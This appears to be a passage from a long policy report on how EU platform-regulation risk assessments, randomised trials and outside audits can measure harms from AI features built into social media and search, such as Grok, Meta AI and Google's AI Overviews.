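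Scott and Jahangir's main findings about Meta and Snapchat concern children. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors. Snapchat added the risks that children under 13 get onto the service and that criminals recruit children through it. Both companies' apps also include a chatbot (Meta AI and My AI), and a twelve-year-old who gets past Snapchat's age limit may well end up talking to My AI. Hacker and colleagues wanted assessors to look for combined risks like this one, which an assessor who treats age checks and chatbots as separate topics will probably miss.

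TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 207,000 a day. About 70% were labelled automatically. TikTok can therefore apply a label on a very large scale.

The figure is much less informative about risk. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether it covers all the synthetic content on the platform. If TikTok labels nine out of ten AI videos, about 8 million went unlabelled, compared with another 75.7 million if it labels only half. The figure could rise because there are more AI videos or because detection has improved, and some labels may be wrong.

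A count of videos also doesn't measure exposure. One unlabelled video with ten million views could mislead more people than a hundred thousand that nobody watches. The count doesn't separate harmless videos of cartoon cats from faked videos of politicians, or videos made with TikTok's own tools from those made with other tools. TikTok has the data to estimate prevalence, but it would have to draw a random sample of viewings, have people check each video carefully, and publish the share that was synthetic and the share of those that had a label.

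### The assessment that should come first

X's method depends on the yearly report covering the past year, because it estimates probability from past enforcement and scale from past complaints. A feature that nobody has used yet has neither, so a company can't produce an ad hoc assessment simply by running the same method early. It needs other evidence, such as red-team tests of the feature as users will encounter it, a small trial, or the record of a similar product.

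X wrote in 2025 that all its products go through safety checks before deployment, and that it follows a process for identifying features likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. The public text doesn't name any feature that went through this process, or describe any test or result. X also said the checks ensure "a scaled and monitored approach" to launches, which suggests that some of the checking happens while a feature is reaching its first users. Releasing a feature gradually is sensible, but it doesn't provide evidence about the feature's risks before release.

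The best precedent for enforcing the duty to assess risks before launching a feature is the TikTok Lite case, which did not involve a chatbot. In April 2024 TikTok launched the app in France and Spain with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends. The Commission asked for the risk assessment that TikTok should have made before the launch. When TikTok missed the deadline, the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok replied that the rewards were closed to under-18s and had a daily limit. Two days later TikTok suspended the programme itself, and that August it made a binding commitment to keep the programme out of the EU.

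The case moved quickly because the Commission only had to show that a risk assessment was missing, without proving that anyone had become addicted. For an embedded model, this is probably the strongest feature of the ad hoc duty, since a missing assessment is visible on the first day, while harm may take months to measure. But TikTok's commitment closed the case without a finding that it had broken the law, so the Commission never had to define what makes an impact critical. The risk was also easy to see in TikTok's design, which paid people to keep watching. It is much harder to see when a platform puts a new version of a model behind an existing text box.

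The European Commission's investigation of Grok may settle some of these questions. The Commission is examining whether X filed an ad hoc assessment and whether it properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's well-being. X could have failed on either count alone, by filing a careless assessment on time or by understanding the risks well but filing nothing.

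If a Grok assessment exists, the public should eventually see it alongside X's yearly reports. Researchers could then compare X's forecast with what happened after release, which would be one of the most informative tests of whether pre-release assessment works.

### What the auditors and regulators add

Independent auditors are supposed to act as a check on companies' risk assessments. The clearest audit verdict of 2026 concerned Pornhub rather than a chatbot. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its whole site, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running, as Scott and Jahangir report. An auditor can therefore reject a paying client's reasoning as well as check its procedures. But the repeated rating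 suggests that a verdict doesn't have much force by itself.

Auditors are in a weaker position when a company leaves an embedded model out of its risk assessment. FTI could disagree with Pornhub because Pornhub had explained its position on age checks. If a company writes nothing about its chatbot, the auditor must first decide that the chatbot belongs in the assessment, which requires interpreting "related system" while the Commission is still investigating the question. An auditor could properly do that, but it would be professionally safer to check the thirteen risks on the list.

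Even a good audit has a limited scope. Scott and Jahangir warn that the reports and audits measure companies against the risks named in the law and don't address whether companies are keeping people safe.

The Board's overview draws on the published reports of 25 services, audits, outside research and submissions from civil society groups. It covers the year to 16 February 2026, which includes the weeks when Grok's images were spreading. The Board lists generative AI features "embedded" in large platforms as a factor that can worsen risks to minors, and it notes that sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, had spread widely on some platforms. It names neither X nor Grok in that passage. The company reports that it quotes on CSAM and gender-based violence are from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Google and two pornography sites. The open investigation may explain why the Board was cautious,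 since it states that nothing in the overview is a judgement on compliance.

The Board's overview mostly attributes concerns about AI tools built into platforms to civil society groups and independent researchers. It usually cites companies for more general remarks, for example that generative AI lowers the barriers to making fake images. Among the civil society groups, Stiftung Digitale Chancen, a German digital rights group, wrote that abuse imagery and deepfake nudes were increasing rapidly through AI functions embedded in social media. The bff, an association of German women's counselling centres, complained that platforms often analyse abuse only on their own services, while the centres see abusers use technology to extend violence that already exists elsewhere. An assessment that covers only activity on X would miss an ex-husband sending an image made by Grok to his former wife's employer.

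The Board also wrote that risk factors should be considered together, because their interaction may shape the risk. This is close to the reciprocal analysis that Hacker and colleagues propose. But the overview mostly discusses AI systems and recommender systems under separate labels, with a few sentences on each. It comes closest to describing a combined risk when it cites researchers as saying that views and engagement can worsen health misinformation from integrated AI features.

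*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, by Ann-Kathrin Watolla of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin, criticised the Board's first overview for being mainly descriptive. The second overview is better organised and sorts safeguards by type of service, but the criticism still largely applies. The Board says its aim for now is to map the measures that companies report, without calling any of them good practice. The overview also leaves out harms that have occurred, so a regulator cannot learn from it whether any platform's forecast was right.

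*DSA Risk Assessment 2.0*, by the civil society groups Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, compared companies' second round of public reports on elections and civic debate against four benchmarks. One is whether a company treats a risk as structural, arising from how the service works, or as misuse by malicious users. Another is whether an outsider could measure if the safeguards work.

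X's account of CSAM does badly on both. It repeatedly describes "bad actors" who probe X's defences. That fits people who trade abuse images fairly well, but it fits poorly with a feature that makes such images for anyone who asks, because the user needs no skill and there are hardly any defences to probe. The numbers are also redacted, so nobody can measure the effect of the safeguards from the published text.

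Under Recital 90 of the Act, companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected by a risk. This can take little effort, but companies seem slow to do it. X's list of its dealings with outside groups consists largely of training sessions, exchanges of information and free advertising credits, including credits for a French campaign on non-consensual nudity. These may do some good. But X also assumed, for example, that the number of user reports roughly reflects how far a harm reaches, and a few hours with people whose intimate pictures had been posted on the platform without their consent might have shown that this assumption was wrong.

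## Randomised experiments on live platforms

X estimated the scale of some harms from user reports, which can fall while a harm grows. A platform can measure a feature's effects much more directly by giving it to some users at random and comparing them with the rest.

### Why random assignment works

Google shows AI Overviews on only some searches, so an obvious way to study them is to compare searches with and without them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) did this with a panel of users. About 18% of their searches produced an overview. Users clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They clicked a source cited in the overview on only 1% of visits to pages with one.

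The paper makes no causal claims, and people might have clicked less on pages with overviews even if the overviews hadn't been there. Google decides which searches get an overview, and it may choose questions that a sentence or two can answer.

The same person can't do the same search at the same moment both with and without the overview, so researchers compare randomly assigned groups instead. If a coin toss decides who sees overviews, the two groups will on average be alike in age, habits, the questions they ask and everything nobody thought to measure. Any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the overviews.

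### Hiding AI answers from searchers

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran this experiment without Google's help. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a Chrome extension for a planned two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension hid every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's usual page. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The table shows how often participants clicked unpaid links to other websites.

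| Clicks per search | Usual page | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that trigger an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| All other searches | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38% where they appeared and raised the share of searches with no such click from 54% to 72%. The bottom row is a check on the method. The extension had no Overviews to hide on those searches, and the groups behaved almost identically. In a later analysis of the same experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%.

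The table also shows what an observer would have concluded without an experiment. On the usual page, searches with an overview got 0.38 clicks on average, 40% fewer than the 0.63 for searches without one. This is very close to the true effect, so Google's choice of which searches got an overview hardly mattered here, but nobody could have known that without the group whose overviews were hidden.

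Since 42% of searches triggered an overview, the loss comes to about 15% of all clicks on unpaid links. This matters for risk because the linked page is one place where a reader might discover that the summary is wrong. Users were equally satisfied with and without overviews, but that is little reassurance about safety, because someone who is given the wrong dose of a medicine and believes it can still be satisfied.

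Agarwal and Sen sent a third group of 295 people to Google's conversational AI Mode for every search. Many of them removed the extension or installed another one to avoid AI Mode. Those who stayed clicked on fewer websites, but they were no longer a random sample, so the researchers treated this result as exploratory.

### Measuring a search engine's power

Clicks fell only when the overview was at the top of the page. But Google chose the positions, so searches with an overview at the top may have differed in other ways. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) randomised position, but for ordinary links rather than overviews.

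They wanted to measure performative power, which is how much a platform can change what people do by changing its algorithm. The idea builds on the theory of performative prediction. In slightly simplified notation,

power = max over *a* of the average over *q* of E|*z*₀(*q*) − *z*ₐ(*q*)|.

Here *q* is a user or a search, and *a* is a change the platform could make. The outcome is *z*₀ under the current algorithm and *z*ₐ after the change, for example 1 if the user clicks a certain link and 0 if not. E is the expected value. Because the formula takes the largest effect of any possible change, the measured effect of one change is a lower bound on the platform's power.

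For five months, 85 volunteers used a browser extension called Powermeter. Each time they searched, it randomly left the results alone or rearranged them, which took about 40 milliseconds. Each person therefore contributed to several experimental groups, and together they produced 45,625 usable clicks. When the extension swapped Google's top two results, the original top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24%. Moving it to third place cut its clicks by more than half. On searches where Google showed shopping boxes, the ads, the boxes and a drop of one place together cut its clicks by 66%.

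The researchers recruited people they trusted, so the sample isn't representative. They also had to assume that rearranging the results of one search doesn't affect how the same person behaves in their next search, which is plausible only if the changes are too small to annoy anyone. The European Commission once tried an experiment on Bing and had to stop after a week because the changes made the results worse for users.

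Placing an AI answer above the links is another change a search engine can make, so the drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen found is also evidence of Google's power. Neither experiment measured whether people came to believe something false.

### Trials that the company runs itself

Companies call this kind of comparison an A/B test. Some randomly chosen users get version B of a product while the others keep version A. In a staged rollout, a company releases a feature to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. In a long-term holdout, it keeps a small random group without the feature for months after everyone else has it.

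A staged rollout is an experiment only if the platform chooses the first users at random. If paying subscribers get an image tool in March and everyone else gets it in May, a comparison in April mixes the tool's effect with the differences between subscribers and other users. A holdout is more useful for slow effects. For example, Meta could stop its recommender from using the AI chats of a random 1% of users for six months. Comparing their feeds and later chats with everyone else's would show how strong the feedback between the assistant and the feed is.

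Randomised trials on a live platform fall between assessment before release and monitoring afterwards. A trial on 1% of Instagram's EU users releases the feature to about 2.6 million people. A platform probably still has to make an ad hoc risk assessment before a limited launch, since TikTok Lite was live in only two EU countries when the Commission demanded its assessment.

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the Washington Post, which is far smaller than Google but tested a similar feature before its public launch. For 38 days in autumn 2024, the Post randomly assigned 37,561 readers who searched its website, and 10,922 of them got an AI answer above the usual results. These readers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles overall. Agarwal and Sen, by contrast, found no change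 in the number of searches on Google. The same kind of feature can evidently have different effects on different services, so a platform shouldn't assume that another company's result applies to its own service.

Lee and colleagues also conclude that AI answers gave readers more information in common. The share of readers who encountered the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%. That increase depends on counting an AI answer as consumed whenever it appears on the screen. For opened articles alone, the share was slightly lower with AI answers (35.1%) than without (36.9%). The researchers also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, and acknowledge that broad coverage doesn't make a summary accurate.

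A company's choice of success measure matters just as much in its own tests. A search without a click can mean that the AI answer helped or that the person gave up. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) proposes a measure trained on human-reviewed search sessions to distinguish the two. In one company's workflow it was about 2.5 times as sensitive, so each test needed fewer users. A platform could adapt this approach to measure harm, for instance by having pharmacists check a random sample of the medical answers in each group.

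No published trial seems to have tested chatbot replies in a live feed, such as those from @grok. The closest is *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), an experiment with AI tools that the researchers built on OpenAI's models. They instructed one tool to encourage users to like and comment. Another company's chatbot, with different instructions and a real audience, could affect people quite differently.

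### What experiments on feeds have found

There is more evidence about ranking. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on a series of studies of Facebook and Instagram. Tech Policy Press's *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies* lists six papers, published between July 2023 and December 2024. One of them, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), reports an experiment that moved consenting users from the usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The change altered the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

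Bagchi and colleagues, in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook's usual feed had been altered at the time. According to Courthouse News, Meta made 63 emergency changes to it in early November 2020 to push down untrustworthy news about the election. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the changes reduced views of misinformation by at least 24%.

Suppose people normally see 100 false posts a month on the usual feed and 90 on a chronological one. The emergency changes then cut the usual feed's number to 76 and leave the chronological feed's at 90. An experiment run that month would find 18% more false posts on the chronological feed, even though it normally shows 10% fewer. The randomised comparison is still valid, but it compares the chronological feed with a temporary emergency version of the usual one.

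The objection is strong for exposure to misinformation. It also makes the null result on attitudes harder to apply to ordinary months, but it doesn't show that the result was wrong. A platform could prevent the problem by giving researchers a log of every change to the feed during the study.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter without the platform's cooperation. In February 2023, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking put first for each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Compared with the newest tweets, those the ranking chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and made readers feel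 worse about that side (by 0.17).

Everyone rated both sets of tweets, so the researchers randomised the order of the tweets but didn't randomly assign people to different feeds. The study therefore measures immediate reactions and can't show lasting changes in attitude. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the engagement-based feed, yet participants valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The usual A/B test would miss this problem if it measured only time spent.

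*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on real X feeds in the summer of 2024. A language model scored political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. A browser extension then moved posts with at least four of these signs down the feed for some participants and added such posts for others. The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with the changes in place for the last seven.

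Participants who saw 91% less of this content felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare shifts of this size to about three years of change in American society, which is a large change for one week. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly double the estimate. The changes in exposure also shifted anger by about five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no effect on emotions in the survey afterwards.

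The differences in engagement were not statistically significant, so a platform might lose little engagement by ranking posts this way. The study is also one of the few live experiments in which a language model reorders a feed, although it tested the researchers' ranker and not X's.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the null result at Meta. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

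| Change, in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Neither switch affected party identification or hostility between the parties. The accounts that people follow probably explain part of the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those activists, so they would have kept seeing the activists' posts after switching to a chronological feed. Meta's experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, so it could have missed an effect of this kind.

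This explanation is plausible but not certain. Participants had chosen their original feeds, and people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The results in the middle column come from only about 1,200 people. X has since moved to a recommender based on Grok, so the size and direction of the effects may have changed.

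If the explanation is right, a company that creates a holdout by removing a feature from people who have used it for a year may find no effect, even if the feature changed them a great deal. To detect the change, the company needs a group that never had the feature, which it can only create at launch.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 1% of users receive harassing images each month, and a new feature would raise this to 1.1%. A trial should have a low chance of a false alarm if the feature does nothing (the significance level, usually 5%) and a high chance of detecting a real effect (the power, usually 80%). The number of people needed in each group is approximately

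*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the feature. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With 0.01 and 0.011, *n* is about 163,000. Small effects are expensive because the difference is squared, so an effect half as large needs roughly four times as many people.

| Rate without the feature | Rate with the feature | People needed in each group |
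|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million |

A study the size of Gauthier and colleagues', split into two equal groups, could detect the doubling in the top row. It would almost certainly miss a rise from 1% to 1.1%, which among Instagram's 259 million EU users would mean 259,000 more people harmed every month. Instagram could detect that rise by testing little more than 0.1% of those users. If a platform doesn't test for harms of this size, outside researchers can't fill the gap.

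Even platforms struggle to detect rare harms and effects on small groups. If the rise from 1% to 1.1% occurred only among people with eating disorders, and they made up 1% of users, the company would need 16.3 million users in each arm of the experiment to include enough of them, and it would have to know which users had eating disorders.

Trials can also raise false alarms. A company that tracks 100 unrelated measures at the 5% significance level should expect about five alarms from a harmless feature. It could then easily dismiss a real alarm, so it should decide before the trial which few measures would stop the launch if they showed harm.

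### When the feature affects people who don't have it

The formula assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. This is often false on a social network, a problem statisticians call interference. If half the users get an image generator, the other half will see the images too.

Suppose 1% of users see an abusive AI image each month before a platform launches its own image generator. Giving the generator to everyone would raise that share by 2 percentage points through the posts people see, and giving it to half of users would raise it by 1 point. People who have the generator also see a few abusive images in its gallery, which adds another 0.2 points for them. The company tests the generator on a random half of users.

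| Comparison | With the generator | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half of users | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.2 points |
| Random half of regions | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.8 points |
| Everyone compared with no one | 3.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 points |

The trial shows an increase of 0.2 points, but the real effect of a full launch is eleven times as large. The trial underestimates the effect because the generator had already harmed the control group. Adding participants would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

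Assigning whole regions, as in the middle row, removes most of the error. The calculation assumes that 80% of the posts people see come from their own region and the rest from all regions equally. A company can also assign clusters of accounts that mostly interact with each other. This should work fairly well for family groups on WhatsApp but less well for X, where the feed shows people many posts from strangers.

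Randomising by region greatly reduces statistical power, because people in the same region share news, schools and local scandals. The correction for shared errors applies here too. With *m* people per region and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, a trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many participants. With 10,000 people per region and a correlation of only 0.001, that is a factor of 11, so each group needs 1.8 million people instead of 163,000.

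Larger regions don't solve this, because a region never provides more information than 1/ρ independent people, or 1,000 in this example, however many people live there. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.1%, the company would need at least 163 regions in each group, but the EU has only 27 countries. The company could divide the countries into smaller regions, but then more posts would cross the borders.

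Interference can also make an effect look too large. If an AI writing tool helps its users' posts take attention from other people's posts, those users will gain many views in a trial but may gain nothing once everyone has the tool.

Some effects appear only when the whole platform changes. Milli and colleagues point out that Meta's election experiments couldn't capture how ranking changes what people post. Changing the feeds of a few thousand participants won't make politicians write angrier posts. Likewise, we learn little from hiding AI Overviews from 374 people about how much health information publishers will still produce after years of lower traffic.

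### Consent and withholding

Gauthier and colleagues obtained approval from a university ethics committee and consent from their participants. Companies generally rely on their terms of service to run A/B tests without asking each user.

There is a good argument for letting companies test risky features. If a feature raises the rate of a harm from 1% to 1.1%, a trial on 163,000 people harms about 163 more of them. Releasing it to all of Instagram's EU users without a trial would harm 259,000 more, and the company might never find out. It also seems odd to ask for consent for a trial on a few people but not for releasing the same feature to everyone.

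But the argument works only if the company is unsure whether the feature is harmful. If testers have already found that an image tool will undress people in photographs on request, a trial would harm more people and teach the company little that is useful. The users who agree to a trial also can't consent for the people in the photographs.

Asking for consent can also make a trial's sample less representative. Gauthier and colleagues' survey company approached about 9,800 active X users, and only half completed the study. People who refuse to join or drop out may be the ones a feature would affect most.

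Withholding a feature can be as troubling as imposing one. If a company builds a filter that directs suicidal users to a crisis line, withholding it from a control group for six months would leave some people without help that already exists. Rolling it out to users in random order over two weeks would be easier to defend, especially if the company couldn't switch it on for everyone at once. Such a short trial would show whether the filter led more people to contact the crisis line, but probably not whether it reduced deaths.

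## Audits by outsiders: test accounts, collected posts and donated data

Platforms run most trials of their own features and don't have to publish the results. Outsiders who can't switch a feature on or off can still record what a platform shows without asking the company. But what they record depends on which accounts, volunteers or questions they happen to use, so the sample is usually the weakest part of an audit.

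### Accounts that researchers control

In a test-account audit, researchers open accounts, have a program use them according to set rules, and record what the recommender shows. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul (2025) created hundreds of TikTok accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia, fed each one partisan videos, and then collected the recommendations. Across 323 experiments and about 394,000 videos, the recommendations skewed towards Republican content. Differences in likes, views and followers didn't explain the skew, which came mainly from content attacking the other side.

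Scripted accounts are crude imitations of people. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had a language model, GPT-4o, play the users of 1,120 accounts on X instead:

1. They wrote 14 personas, using census data and a survey of American political types.
2. They opened 80 accounts for each persona, all with identical instructions. Twenty were a baseline, and the others differed from it in one thing X could see or infer: age, gender or location.
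3. Each account followed some of the accounts X suggested. From 5 to 28 November 2024 it then browsed eight times a day for about ten minutes, half the time on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed.
4. For every post, GPT-4o chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.
5. Automated classifiers labelled the posts, which the accounts had seen more than 200,000 times in total.

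The researchers then calculated how much the algorithmic For You feed amplified each kind of post compared with Following. If political posts made up 12% of For You and 8% of Following, for instance, the amplification would be 12/8 − 1, or 50%. They found that For You amplified toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning ones. Right-leaning personas saw a smaller share of left-leaning posts in For You than in Following. Changing a persona's age, gender or location made little difference on average, though it shifted some personas' feeds in opposite directions.

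The main threat to these results is that GPT-4o may not behave like the people it imitates. Morosini and colleagues argue that its biases cancel out because all copies of a persona behave alike. This is true when they compare a "25-year-old" with a "55-year-old" who has the same instructions, but not for the amplification figures. If GPT-4o likes more political posts than a real person would, X will start showing it more of them. The instructions also nudged it to react to at least one post in five, while many real users mostly just scroll.

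### Feeds that real users hand over

Data donation avoids this problem by using real people. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American X users. According to 404 Media, the researchers set quotas for ethnicity, gender and partisanship and collected both feeds through a browser extension in September and October 2024. Participants filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and dominance. The researchers scored the posts on the same values and compared each user's feeds with that user's answers.

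X's ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The effect was larger for Democrats. The ranking probably amplified conflicting posts because people often reply to posts that annoy them, and it gave replies much more weight than likes, even though replies made up less than 7% of interactions.

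Quotas can't make volunteers fully representative, since people who let an extension record their feeds are probably less worried about privacy than most. The result may also be out of date. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in August 2026 that "this is no longer true", as quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. A month earlier, X had multiplied the weight of the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, and Bier credited this change with a large fall in ragebait. Outsiders would have to collect the feeds again to check that.

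Users can also ask a platform for a copy of their data under EU privacy law and pass it on to researchers. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 survey participants to donate their TikTok histories this way and obtained records of 4.2 million video views. The researchers accepted only histories with at least 90 days of use, which gave them better data but excluded occasional users. They also had to infer how long people watched each video from the videos' start times.

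Donated data could let outsiders study private conversations with an assistant such as Meta AI. People might be much less willing to share those than a list of videos, and the data exports may be incomplete. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), an audit of exports from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, notes that earlier studies had raised concerns about the reliability of such exports.

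### Reading the code of X's ranker

Both audits of X used data from late 2024, and X has since moved to a ranker based on Grok. The company published code for it on 20 January 2026 and a major update on 15 May, according to a walkthrough by the developer nisalrenuja (2026).

xAI's *x-algorithm*, the public repository, describes how the ranker works. One component, Thunder, supplies posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, finds posts by everyone else. A neural network based on Grok then predicts how likely this user is to like each post, reply to it, share it and so on, using what the user has engaged with before. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

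score = *w*(like) × *P*(like) + *w*(reply) × *P*(reply) + …

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top. Suppose a holiday photograph has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while an insult has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies have equal weight, the photograph scores 0.11 and the insult 0.07. If a reply counts five times as much as a like, the scores are 0.15 and 0.19, so the insult comes first even though the code is the same.

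*Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, pointed out in January that the release appeared to lack these weights and did not include the training data. In it, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that biases once visible as rules are now hidden inside the trained model. According to PPC Land, X had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", so few rules are left to read. Wiedemann also expects the model to favour right-wing populists because their posts provoke strong reactions. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the code.

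Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined the version of its code that X published in 2025. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code to whatever produced it. In 13 places the trace ended at a model, service, list or setting that X hadn't released. All 30 ranking weights had a published default of zero, which would give every post a score of zero.

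In that version Grok could label posts as spam or low quality, but X didn't publish its definitions of either. Another label marked a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no ranking step that used it. They also found code, switched off by default, that could log how many posts of each kind a user had received.

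Reading code can reveal things that are hard to detect with a test account. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 version no longer applies those boosts, but subscriber status is still an input to the ranking model. A researcher with legal access to X's data could investigate how much that input matters.

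The 2025 code also contained a ranking model called Phoenix, but it was switched off. In the 2026 release, Phoenix ranks the whole For You feed. As of early December 2026, no outside audit of what people have seen since that change seems to have appeared.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Grok's public answers are easier to study than its ranking, because they are posts that researchers can collect. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) gathered 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests on X between February and September 2025, addressed to Grok or to Perplexity, a rival assistant that also answers on X. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots, which implies a total of about 22 million. The most common message to Grok was "is this true?", according to Indicator. A newer version of the paper counts 1,555,275 requests, according to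 *Fact-check?* (2026).

The researchers had professional fact-checkers rate a sample of 100 posts. Grok's verdicts agreed with theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. The fact-checkers also disagreed among themselves on many of the posts where Grok differed from them, so those differences don't always mean Grok was wrong. In the newer version, with 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. These rates are nearly equal, but with so few posts the true gap could easily be several points.

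The versions of Grok tested through the API did better than the public account, and they agreed with the fact-checkers about as much as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. A developer who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated how well Grok checks facts on X.

The two bots can also be compared without a human judge. On posts that both had rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called a claim true and the other called it false, so at least one was wrong. At least one of the bots therefore had an error rate of 6.8% or more on these posts. The real rate could be much higher, because both bots can make the same mistake.

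People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity. A platform could therefore change who believes the corrections by replacing one model with another of equal accuracy.

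*Asking Grok* (2026) analysed 169,137 posts that called on Grok and found that the median reply got 44 views, partly because nearly 80% of the requests were deep in existing threads. This makes it less likely that Grok's ordinary replies sway large audiences, but the median doesn't show the reach of the few replies that spread widely. Grok also answered before X's crowd-written corrections, called Community Notes, appeared, so when Grok is wrong, the first correction readers see is false.

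All this evidence comes from posts that someone chose to question in public, so it leaves out private conversations with Grok. An average over several months can also hide bad days. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) covers only the first days of the war in June 2025, when many people wanted facts checked and reliable reports were probably scarce.

### Health questions in Google Search

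Google's AI Overviews leave no public posts to collect, so researchers must run their own searches. The most thorough health audit of this kind is *Does the Citation Matter?* by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026). Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations. Doctors had written a marking scheme for each question, with points for what a good answer contains and penalties for dangerous or misleading claims. The researchers saved each overview, the pages it cited and the top five ordinary results, and used another model, GPT-4.1, to do the marking.

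| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions that produced an overview | 96.4% |
| Points earned for accuracy | 54.2% |
| Points earned for completeness | 21.6% |
| Emergency questions with a suitably urgent referral | 94.9% |
| Overviews with a harmful or inaccurate claim, where doctors had named one to avoid | 22.2% |

About 89% of the lost accuracy points were for things the overview left out, so the accuracy score doesn't mean that 46% of the statements were false. The last row is more worrying. In one case, the correct advice depended on a drug becoming toxic within days, and the claim to avoid was that blood tests every two weeks would be enough.

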